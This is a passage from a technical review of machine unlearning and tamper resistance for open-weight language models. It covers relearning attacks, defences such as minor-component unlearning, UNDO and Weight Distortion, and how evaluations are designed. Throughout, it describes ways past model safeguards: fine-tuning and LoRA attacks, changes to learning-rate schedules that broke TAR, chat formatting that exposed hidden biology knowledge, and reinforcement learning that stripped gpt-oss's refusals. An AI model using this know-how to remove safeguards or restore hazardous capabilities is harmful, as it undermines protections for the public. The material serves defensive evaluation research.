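| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% | 42.1% | 46.7% | 23.8% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% | 23.3% | 47.9% | 18.2% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 4.8% | 29.4% | 13.0% |

The Qwen model was Qwen-2.5-3B. SSIUU was the most robust method in every column. Llama also kept more of its other knowledge about celebrities with SSIUU than with gradient difference (84.7% compared with 81.0%, down from 89.2% originally).

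Yang and colleagues used three-option questions and tested only facts that the unlearned model had got wrong, so every method started at 0%. A model that had truly forgotten these facts and guessed again would score about 33%. All of SSIUU's scores are at or below that level, as are NPO's on Llama, so the gap between the two methods on Llama is not evidence that one erased more than the other.

SSIUU only partly prevented relearning on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. After retraining on 10% of the forget set, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones rose from 17.8% to 31.8% with SSIUU, and from 19.3% to 45.4% with gradient difference. Retraining on Alpaca barely changed the overlap for either method.

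### Directions that are cheap to restore

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a more general account of why relearning is fast. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on a forget set and computed the principal components of these activations, the directions in which they vary most from one token to another. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning changed the activations mainly along these components, and relearning often reversed over 90% of that change, but much less of the change along the minor components.

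Their explanation uses a linear approximation of training. Let σ_k² be the variance of the activations along component k. Unlearning produces a squared change roughly proportional to σ_k², because the gradients are largest where the activations vary most. If the relearner's data share the same dominant components, the share of the change that T steps of relearning undo is about

1 − exp(−c σ_k² T),

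where c is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only 2.3% along the second, and would need 100 times as many steps to reach 90% there. Ordinary unlearning therefore puts most of its effect where relearning can remove it most cheaply. Xiao and colleagues add that minor components carry details specific to single examples, so the gradients from different relearning examples tend to cancel along them.

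The argument covers only the return of the original activations. Someone trying to undo the unlearning wants the model's answers, and training might recover those without restoring the activations. When Wei and colleagues froze the weights that mattered most for refusals, training still produced answers by changing other weights.

Minor-component unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant part of each activation before computing the forget term. With RMU, the term becomes

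‖P(h) − c·u‖², where P(h) = h − Σₖ (h · vₖ) vₖ.

The sum covers K directions, namely the average activation and the K − 1 strongest components around it. A change along these directions no longer lowers the loss, so unlearning has to take effect along other directions.

The attack was much heavier than those in the SAM and ILU experiments. Xiao and colleagues unlearned a full set of hazardous facts, retrained the model on 80% of them for up to 100 passes, and tested it on the other 20%. They recorded the highest smoothed accuracy during the attack. Besides RMU, they used MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of the network's MLP blocks to be perpendicular to their original values, and CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the gradients. Each cell gives accuracy before and after relearning.

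| Method | Computer security | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% |
| NPO | 23.9% → 57.1% | 25.9% → 66.7% |
| NPO with SAM | 27.7% → 57.7% | 29.2% → 61.9% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% → 53.9% | 28.0% → 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% |

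SAM's protection for NPO almost disappeared under this attack. MCU on its own did little for RMU either, and most of the improvement came from combining MLP Breaking with CIR. Adding MCU to that combination brought a further gain, while general knowledge stayed at about 64.5%, compared with 65.1% for the original model. Xiao and colleagues fairly describe SAM's benefits as inconsistent, but SAM beat MCU on computer security when both built on the same base.

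A control experiment supports the account of dominant components. With everything else fixed, Xiao and colleagues removed the top directions, an equal number of middle ones, or random ones. After relearning, accuracy on computer security was 31.6%, 36.9% and 37.6% respectively. The order was the same on biology, with a smaller gap. This shows that the choice of directions matters, not just the restriction. A similar comparison is missing for the refusal direction.

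They also tried an attack aimed at the method itself, which trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on the 80%. Accuracy on computer security reached 28.7% with MCU and 35.8% without it. The attack needs a copy of the original model, which an attacker could simply use directly, so it is more useful for testing the mechanism than for modelling a realistic threat.

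Some of the differences are small given how few questions were tested. The sets contain 203 questions on computer security and 144 on biology, which leaves about 41 and 29 for the final test. Xiao and colleagues also chose K partly by how well the model resisted the same relearning attack. On biology, K = 2 gave 36.7% after relearning, worse than without MCU, while values from 4 to 32 gave 24.2% to 26.4%. A developer who picks K before knowing the relearner's data and budget could do worse than the table suggests.

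## Should an unlearned model move far from its original weights?

In the two-weight example of hidden knowledge, the model that relearned more slowly had also moved further from its starting weights, by 1.27 compared with 1. A developer that wants to delete knowledge might therefore do better to reward distance from the original model. This seems to contradict the advice for fine-tuning, where a provider that wants to preserve refusals penalises distance from the aligned model.

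Staying near the starting model in fine-tuning is compatible with moving away from it in unlearning, because the starting models differ. The aligned model refuses fraud requests, so staying near it tends to preserve the refusals. In unlearning, the original model still contains the hazardous knowledge, so staying near it may preserve that knowledge. If the insurance company fine-tunes an unlearned model, the provider should therefore measure drift from the unlearned model. A penalty on distance from the original would pull the weights back towards those that contained the knowledge the developer removed.

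The original model also has ordinary abilities worth keeping. Very different weights can produce the same behaviour, so a developer can try to move the weights away from their original values while keeping the outputs on ordinary text close to the original model's.

### Forgotten images that come back

The main evidence for moving far from the original weights comes from image classifiers. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) uses them because it is practical to retrain a small network from scratch without the forget set and compare the unlearned model against it. There is no such clear standard for removing hazardous knowledge from a language model, since the model can infer some of that knowledge from facts it is allowed to keep.

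The experiment used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, trained on the 50,000 small photographs in CIFAR-10. The forget set was 500 atypical pictures of aeroplanes, a tenth of that class. Typical pictures would have been useless for the test, because a network classifies them correctly even if it has never seen them. The network retrained without the forget set classified just under 50% of the atypical pictures correctly.

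Several unlearning methods brought the original network's accuracy down to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned networks on only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for some methods, including random relabelling and SCRUB. Random relabelling trains the network on random labels for the forget set, and SCRUB pushes the network's predictions on that set away from those of the original network. The retrained network's accuracy stayed just under 50% after the same fine-tuning.

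This is strong evidence that the unlearned networks still contained the information, because the fine-tuning data did not include the forgotten pictures and the retrained network could not predict their labels after the same fine-tuning. The result was similar when the 500 atypical pictures came from all ten classes. In another test, with SCRUB, fine-tuning on pictures from the original training data restored more of the forgotten information than fine-tuning on new pictures of the same kind.

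### Weight distance and loss barriers

Siddiqui and colleagues compared the networks' weights in two ways. The first was the L2 distance, ‖θ_u − θ₀‖, between the unlearned weights θ_u and the original weights θ₀. The models that relearned fastest had moved the least. Models unlearned with two older methods resisted relearning better and had moved further. Both methods fine-tune on the retain set while shrinking the weights. Fine-tuning without the shrinking failed to remove the forget set at all.

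The second was linear mode connectivity, which asks what happens on the straight line between two models:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθ_u, with t going from 0 to 1.

Two models are linearly connected if performance stays good along the straight line between their weights. If the loss rises along that line, there is a barrier. For example, suppose a model has weights (a, b), its answer is a × b, and the loss is ½(1 − ab)². The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a loss of zero, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), gives a loss of ½.

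A barrier separated the retrained network from the original, even though both had started from the same random weights. A barrier also separated the original from the networks produced by the two older methods that resisted relearning better, but SCRUB's network was still linearly connected to the original.

Researchers also use connectivity to compare two unlearned models. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes a barrier on the forget set in this case as a sudden fall in the loss, because the forgotten material becomes available again partway along the line between the two models. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) found almost no barrier between language models unlearned on a full forget set and those unlearned on a small part of it. This suggests that both versions of unlearning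 reach much the same region of weight space, but it does not show how far either is from the original model.

### Three ways to move away

Siddiqui and colleagues turned these observations into three methods:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set. With 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the network a distance of about 66.
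- Weight Dist Reg minimises L_retain(θ) − λ‖θ − θ₀‖. This is close to L2-SP with the sign reversed, so the network gains by moving away from its starting point.
- Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) minimises the retain loss while raising the loss at the midpoint, (θ + θ₀)/2, on both retain and forget examples. The midpoint term has a weight of only 0.001.

The first two methods have no forget term. They move the network away from its original weights and restore its performance by training on data that excludes the forgotten pictures.

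Both resisted relearning much better than the earlier methods on CIFAR-10. CBFT resisted less well, although it produced the largest barrier, and it moved the weights relatively little. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that distance predicts resistance more reliably than connectivity does. But CBFT resisted well on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, so the ranking may depend on the data.

Applying Weight Dist Reg or CBFT as a second stage after ordinary unlearning usually improved resistance substantially. Applying TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks, did not improve it, although TAR took about nine hours and the other methods about two and a half. TAR's good results on language models evidently did not carry over to this setting.

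The networks that resisted relearning best also had the lowest test accuracy. Weight Dist Reg was also sensitive to its settings. When Siddiqui and colleagues reused the ResNet-18 settings on ResNet-34, which has almost twice as many weights, the method no longer prevented relearning. They describe their findings as consistent across architectures, but this overstates the consistency of Weight Dist Reg, which had been their most robust method.

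### Does distance predict relearning in language models?

Some evidence from language models favours changing a model's internal activations as well as its outputs. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 and Gemma 2B models so that their activations on toxic text became indistinguishable from those on harmless text. Unlike methods that change only the output probabilities, this method made deep changes concentrated in the neurons that encode toxicity, and it resisted relearning better. However, deep changes inside a model do not necessarily mean that its weights have moved far from their original values.

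Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, tested the link between distance and relearning directly. They made two Llama-3.2 models unlearn facts about invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, using five methods and three sizes of forget set, then fine-tuned the 30 resulting models on forget and retain data. The rank correlation between distance and the amount relearned was −0.36, where −1 would mean that models further from their original weights always relearned less. The correlation was −0.10 without the models made by their own method, and slightly positive for the larger Llama model alone.

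The table shows results for that larger, three-billion-parameter model. Extraction strength runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the model completes an unlearned answer from its opening words. The figures are averages over three kinds of relearning data.

| Method | Distance moved | Rise in extraction strength | General performance after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1.5 | 0.284 | 0.664 |
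| NPO | 1.5 | 0.106 | 0.660 |
| Selective Pruning | 191.9 | 0.204 | 0.610 |
| Forget–Retain Pruning | 162.3 | 0.058 | 0.587 |

RMU and NPO moved the model's weights equally far, but the RMU model relearned almost three times as much as the NPO model. Selective Pruning moved the weights more than a hundred times as far as NPO did, and its model also relearned more than the NPO model.

Forget–Retain Pruning is Chen and colleagues' own method. It sets to zero those weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. They also propose a score that measures whether any unlearning method has changed the right weights:

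cos(F, D) − cos(R, D).

D contains the squared change in each weight. F is large for weights whose inputs are more active on the forget set, and R is large for weights whose inputs are more active on the retain set. The gradient for a weight is proportional to its input, so training on ordinary text cannot undo changes to weights whose inputs are inactive on that text. The score had a correlation of −0.78 with relearning, or −0.74 when the paper's own method was excluded. The argument is weaker against an attacker who has the forget data, because that data makes the inputs active again. However, the correlations come from attacks that included such data.

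Chen and colleagues also added random noise to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which moved it almost as far as their pruning method did (404 compared with 443). Its accuracy on the WMDP computer security questions barely changed, from 58.3% to 56.2%, and one pass of fine-tuning on ordinary data lowered it by another 2.7 points. This is essentially the Weight Distortion method with weaker noise and much shorter fine-tuning, so it is not a fair test of that method. It does show that a model can move far from its original weights and lose little accuracy on the questions it is meant to unlearn. Pruning lowered accuracy on the same questions to 42.9%, but it also lowered general knowledge scores by 12 points.

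A model's weights can move without changing any of its answers. A transformer multiplies "query" and "key" values to decide which earlier tokens to attend to, so multiplying the query weights by 8 and dividing the key weights by 8 leaves its outputs the same. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that such rescaling does change how fast a model learns. After they rescaled a 6.9-billion-parameter model whose training data had not been filtered for hazardous biology, it took 225 steps instead of 125 to reach 60% accuracy on the attacker's training questions. This gives little protection, because anyone with the weights can rescale them again in a single pass.

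Spreading an edit over more of the network can make it harder to control. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, used a version of RMU to remove Qwen3-8B's ability to program in Perl. When they edited one layer, all five runs reached the target without damaging Python or Bash too much, but training on eight examples then restored at least half of the lost performance. Edits to three or more layers reached the target without too much damage in at most two of five runs. In one run that edited all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% in six training steps, which left almost no chance to stop in time. The number of layers edited doesn't measure how far the weights moved, but the experiment shows how hard it is to make a large change to one skill alone.

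Very small changes can also be lost when the model is saved. Developers usually train with 32-bit numbers and release the weights in a 16-bit format, which rounds away any change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. For a weight of 0.0123, a change of 0.00003 disappears. In Proud and Fram's early runs with two gentle unlearning methods, the fall in the probability of correct Perl code was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit models than during training. Some of this difference may come from running the model in lower precision rather than storing it that way.

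### Distillation into a new network

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest experiment on this question in language models, because they held behaviour fixed and varied the starting weights. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then used distillation, training two student models to reproduce the oracle's predictions. One student started from the English–Korean model and the other from random weights. Both ended up with nearly the same predictions as the oracle on both languages.

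All three models were then trained on Korean for up to 500 steps, at ten learning rates. The student that started from random weights learned Korean about as fast as the oracle, while the student that started from the English–Korean model relearned it much faster than both. Models trained to forget multiplication and division showed the same pattern. A developer therefore cannot judge a model's resistance to relearning from its outputs alone, even when those outputs match those of a model that never had the knowledge.

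Developers don't have an oracle in practice, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning, and distilled that model into a randomly initialised student. The student resisted relearning much better than its teacher did, and in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. It learned from the teacher's predictions, so it did not inherit the knowledge still hidden in the teacher's weights. The student's resistance still depended on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic test, RMU produced a weaker teacher than the other methods did, and its student was less resistant.

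Training a new network costs about as much as the original training. UNDO, a cheaper version, damages the unlearned network only partly before repairing it by distillation:

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN.

N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network, α sets the fraction of each old weight to remove, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6, a weight of 0.05 shrinks to 0.02 before the noise is added. Larger values of α gave more resistance, but the model then took more training to repair. The noise mattered less, and shrinking the weights without it could also work. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

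These results come from models with 100 million and 300 million parameters. On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO made it harder to relearn the hazardous knowledge in WMDP, but general knowledge scores were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, because they distilled on only 0.015% as much data as its original training used. A developer that already plans to distil a model to make it cheaper to run could unlearn the teacher first with little extra computation.

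### Maximising the relearning delay

A developer can also aim for slow relearning directly. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure it by adding up the model's remaining error on the forget set at each step of relearning:

Σₜ [error after t steps − lowest achievable error].

Suppose two unlearned models both have an error of 80% before relearning, and the lowest achievable error is zero. If one model's error goes through 80, 40, 10 and 0% during relearning, and the other's goes through 80, 70, 60 and 50%, their scores are the sums, 130 and 260.

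Their method changes the weights at every step according to

θₜ = αθₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)N − η∇L_retain + cη∇L_forget,

where η is the learning rate, N is fresh random noise and c is a number below 1. The first two terms shrink the old weights and add noise, like a small dose of UNDO at each step (though α is now the share that the model keeps). The other two preserve performance on the retain set and worsen it on the forget set. Tran and Woo justify the noise with a theorem that gives an upper limit on the delay under simplifying assumptions. Raising an upper limit makes a longer delay possible without guaranteeing one.

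In image classifiers, the method generally produced long delays without much loss of accuracy. A ResNet-50 that unlearned 30% of its training images using the method's noise-only version classified 50.8% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 47.0% for a retrained network and 64.2% for SCRUB. Its accuracy on new images was 54.0%, close to the retrained network's 54.6%.

The results were less encouraging for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Adding noise to an existing unlearning method reduced the nudity score from 0.413 to 0.224, but the delay score fell from 538 to 524, so the model relearned slightly faster. Tran and Woo suggest that the optimiser is responsible, because their theory covers plain gradient descent but they had to use Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. They did not test language models, which people also commonly fine-tune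 with Adam or a variant of it.

### The case against distance

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rejects weight distance as a defence for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. Fine-tuning takes longer when the weights start further from the attacker's goal, but a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for many tasks. The paper also says that attempts to maximise the distance with gradient ascent have been ineffective, though it cites earlier work for this and does not test it again.

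Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different distances. Siddiqui and colleagues measure how far a network has moved from its original weights, whereas Rosati and colleagues mean the distance to any weights that would serve the attacker. The original weights are only one such set. An unlearned model can be far from them and still be close to another set that would let it answer the same hazardous questions, so distance from the original weights is a poor measure of how far an attacker has to move the model.

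The methods also differ in how they change the network. Gradient ascent can leave intact the features that produced the forgotten answers, whereas Weight Distortion and distillation damage or replace the whole network and then rebuild it without the forgotten material. That rebuilding may therefore be what protects the model, with distance only a side effect. This would explain why noise with little retraining removed so little from Qwen, and why UNDO worked less well on Gemma, where the rebuilding used a tiny fraction of the original data.

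How quickly a model relearns also depends on what data the attacker has. In one of Siddiqui and colleagues' tests, the attacker had none of the forgotten pictures, so the model could recover their labels only from its weights. By contrast, an attacker who trains a language model on hazardous biology supplies the missing knowledge, and the model's general abilities help it learn quickly. Even complete removal can then only make relearning as slow as learning for the first time. In one of Rosati and colleagues' tests, the model trained on filtered data started at 40.8% on the WMDP biology questions and passed 60% after about 126 steps.

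## How should a claim of resistance be tested?

A claim of resistance is always a claim about a particular attacker. A model that needs 126 training steps to recover hazardous knowledge is safe from someone who can run 50 steps, but not from someone who can run 5,000. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares such claims to the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover better tools or a longer attack, but the buyer knows what the testers tried.

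### What a test has to fix

A threat model describes the attacker, including the tools they can use. An average over many ordinary fine-tuning jobs is informative if a developer is worried about honest customers, such as the insurance company, but the worst result matters most if the worry is a stranger who wants to remove the safeguard. Most tests of released weights use only fine-tuning, which *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* criticises as incomplete. People who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources.

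The result can depend on how much data the attack uses. In Fan and colleagues' tests, NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation held up well against one pass over 20 forget-set examples, but not against one pass over 60. Reporting only the 20-example attack would have made the defence look strong.

Papers usually give the attacker's compute in training steps, which hides how little time and money the steps take. Qi and colleagues estimated that 1,000-step attacks on a model with eight billion weights took between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. A single Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, could do that in roughly 20 minutes to two hours. The essay *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that another study's 10,000-step attack probably cost about $200. These figures are for small models. Each step takes more compute on a larger model, but the essay's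 author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes with model size.

An attacker can also repeat an attack with other settings or with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the training data. If each run has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is 83%. Averaging results across attacks can hide the ones that succeed. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 30% accuracy on hazardous questions and two raise it to 65%. The average is 32.5%, which looks like good protection, although the attacker has two methods that work. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined reported an average over 28 attacks. For biology, 20 of these attacks used fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, and both got past the defence.

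A test should also check that the attacked model stays useful. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tries 40 settings for each attack on each model and counts only those that lower a general-ability score by at most 10%. Without such a limit, an attack could count as a success when it leaves a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to help, which makes the defence look weaker than it is. Usefulness should be checked before the attack as well, because a defence that wrecks the model will pass any test of hazardous knowledge and so appear stronger than it is.

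### Two published defences, tested again

Qi and colleagues showed how much these choices matter by re-examining RepNoise and TAR. Both methods had done well in their developers' own tests, and Tamirisa and colleagues had called TAR the first method robust to the rigorous attacks they considered.

Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise with the released model and the original code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples and ran each attack five times. The original program had presented the examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. At the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five models was almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2 after the same attack.

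They also repeated three of the attacks on TAR, five times each. In the original paper, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy on hazardous biology questions to about 45%. In the reruns, the highest accuracy across the five runs was above 60% for all three attacks, compared with about 70% for the model before any defence. The published figures for both methods were genuine, but each was only one result within the wide range that the reruns produced.

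Attacks on both defences also generally became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' own training programs with a widely used one from Hugging Face. The RepNoise program had included padding, the filler that brings short texts up to length, in the loss, so part of the attack went into learning to predict filler.

Other changes came from studying how TAR worked. In the attacks that failed, very large gradients in the first few steps made the training loss shoot up, which probably broke the model. When Qi and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule to avoid this, the attack recovered most of the hazardous knowledge every time. TAR evidently still relied on an early explosion in the attacker's loss, despite the switch to an entropy loss.

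The format of the test could also hide knowledge. The first released TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions, the level of guessing, when given each question on its own. Accuracy rose above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers pick out the answer from the full reply. The developers later found biology texts in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, and released a second version. This version no longer had the weakness, but it often replied with nonsense to basic questions such as "What is microbiology?"

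The table compares the second version with the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For TAR, Qi and colleagues used the better result from two prompt formats.

| Test | No defence | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

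A developer who tested only general knowledge would have seen an 11-point drop and missed the near-total loss of ability in school mathematics. The model had also become more willing to answer other kinds of harmful requests.

About 75% of the questions in RepNoise's own test also appeared in the data used for both the defence and the attack, so the test could not show whether either generalised to new questions.

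Qi and colleagues also doubt that either method removed the knowledge. Training the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers, and training TAR on ordinary biology texts largely restored its accuracy on the hazardous questions. The TAR result is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a model can relearn some of the hazardous material from ordinary biology texts.

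The study covered only two defences, and only the biology version of TAR, and it does not show that either defence is useless. Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that TAR resisted tampering better than models without safeguards, but that the same attack could succeed or fail depending on the initialisation. For a developer deciding whether to publish weights, that is close to no defence, because an attacker can try again with another initialisation.

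### Retraining on some facts and asking about others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test to distinguish knowledge still hidden in the model from knowledge it relearned from the attacker's data. The tester takes unlearned facts that can't be inferred from one another and randomly splits them into a training set T and a validation set V. The tester then retrains the model on T and asks it about V.

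Suppose T contains the year the World Health Organization was founded and V contains the year of the first Moon landing. Learning that the first answer is 1948 does not help anyone guess 1969. If the model can answer the Moon landing question again after retraining on T, that fact must have remained in its weights. Unlearning may have trained the model to withhold such facts in general, so undoing this for T also undoes it for V.

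Deeb and Roger define removal using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If Y is the answer to a question and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, the information is gone when

I(U(θ), Y) = 0.

In other words, if the true answer had been different, the weights after unlearning would not have been predictably different. Nobody can calculate this directly for a language model, so accuracy on V after retraining is a rough indicator.

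Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B on three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into subjects with little overlap, and WMDP questions filtered to reduce overlap. T had 628 facts and V had 157. They used gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers to unlearn both T and V, allowing accuracy on other questions to fall by at most 5%. They used plain text for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so that the test would not depend on one format. They averaged each result over two choices of V, which leaves a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points.

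Their main measure is

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining).

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets. If the original model scored 75%, for example, an unlearned model with a recovery rate of 88% would score 66%. The ratio slightly exaggerates recovery because it does not correct for guessing. A model with none of the knowledge would still get 25% of four-option questions right, which is a recovery rate of 33% in this example. Subtracting 25 percentage points from both scores would reduce the recovery rate from 88% to 82%, which is still most of the knowledge.

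Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retained questions fell to 25%, but retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material. The need to preserve other abilities was therefore not the only reason the knowledge survived.

The results were different for invented facts. Deeb and Roger taught a model random names and birthdays, then made it forget them. With gradient difference and training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, roughly what guessing would give if the original model knew most of the birthdays, but with RMU it was still high. Earlier results had suggested that the facts could be recovered, but the dataset had mistakenly given some names more than one birthday. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* reports that correcting the dataset changed this finding but not the results for pretraining facts. Benchmarks built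 on invented facts, such as TOFU, may therefore overstate how well unlearning would remove knowledge learned in pretraining.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that fine-tuning tests may add information to the model they are testing. It found that fine-tuning on some TOFU questions raised accuracy on others, even though each question was about a different person, perhaps because the questions share patterns that help a model guess. Testers can check for this by retraining a model that never knew the facts. Deeb and Roger did this for the birthdays, and the model scored at most 31.2%, not far above guessing. They had no such model for hazardous biology, where one trained on filtered data could serve as the comparison.

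A model that passes the test may still contain the information. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on T might not recover the facts in V. To create a difficult case, Deeb and Roger trained a model to hide some people's birthdays and keep others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The test also works only for separate facts, because a skill such as programming can't be divided into parts that reveal nothing about each other.

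A comparison of two unlearning methods can also mislead if one model has forgotten less than the other before the attack, because it then has less to recover. Xiao and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's test to evaluate their method, minor-component unlearning. They saved the model after every pass of unlearning, attacked each saved version, and compared versions that had nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten facts before the attack. Those trained with their method still recovered less.

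### Scoring the whole attack

Many evaluations measure a model only before and after an attack. A model that holds out for 400 steps is harder to break than one that fails at step 50, but the two may look the same at step 500. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore test a model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions it gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They multiply the two and measure the area under the resulting curve, which they call the tamper resistance integral (TRI):

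TRI = ∫₀ᵀ safety(t) · capability(t) dt,

where t is the training step and T the length of the attack.

Here is an invented example with only three measurements.

| Step | Safety | Capability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 250 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 |

The trapezoid rule joins the points with straight lines, which gives an area of

250 × (0.72 + 0.48)/2 + 250 × (0.48 + 0.14)/2 = 227.5.

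Dividing the area by 500 steps gives an average of 0.455. The published formula leaves out this division, but the published scores lie between 0.145 and 0.358, so Dahlgren and Muhamed must have scaled the area similarly.

The TRI multiplies safety by capability at each step because a model can be safe and capable at different times. Suppose safety is 0.9 in the first half of the attack and 0.1 in the second, while capability is 0.1 and then 0.9. Each averages 0.5, so multiplying the averages would give 0.25, even though the model was never both safe and capable. Multiplying at each step gives a TRI of 0.09.

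The product of safety and capability can still mislead, because it counts every wrong answer as safety, so a model that never knew much biology looks resistant. This may be why the undefended Qwen3 1.7B scored 0.334 and the larger Qwen3 4B only 0.284. TAR came last of the 11 models with 0.145. Its average safety was 0.917 and its average capability 0.144. Guessing would give a safety score of about 0.75, so the TAR model must often have failed to produce a recognisable answer. Its high safety score is therefore evidence that the model is broken, but little evidence of what it has forgotten.

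Small differences in TRI mean little. A Llama 3 model trained to withstand disturbances to its activations scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1. Changing just the number of examples per training step moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, and each test had only 100 questions. The two models also came from different Llama releases. An attacker would keep the most useful version saved during training, so a developer needs to see the lowest point on the safety curve as well as the average.

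### Assuming the safeguards will fail

A developer can avoid relying on resistance by removing the safeguards itself and measuring what the model can then do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this for OpenAI before it released gpt-oss. They assumed a skilled attacker who had good training infrastructure, relevant data and a compute budget of at least $1 million, but could not build such a model from scratch. That budget is about 5,000 times the cost of the $200 attack.

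Reinforcement learning that rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests reduced its refusals to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. The model was also trained to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and in computer security, with 264 hacking puzzles.

They compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below its "High" risk threshold in biology and computer security, and with three open models that attackers could already download. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. In computer security, the extra training made little difference. The model still did worse than o3 on the hacking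 puzzles and, like o3, completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

The exercise also tested a safeguard in the training data. OpenAI had cut several of the biology-related datasets used to pretrain gpt-oss by about half. After Wallace and colleagues trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini not to refuse, the two models did about equally well in biology. Since o4-mini has similar general ability and its data had not been cut in this way, the reduction seems to have had little effect.

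The accuracy of an estimate like this depends on how well the testers tried to make the model dangerous. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have made the model more dangerous. They did not fine-tune the other open models in the same way, which probably exaggerates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

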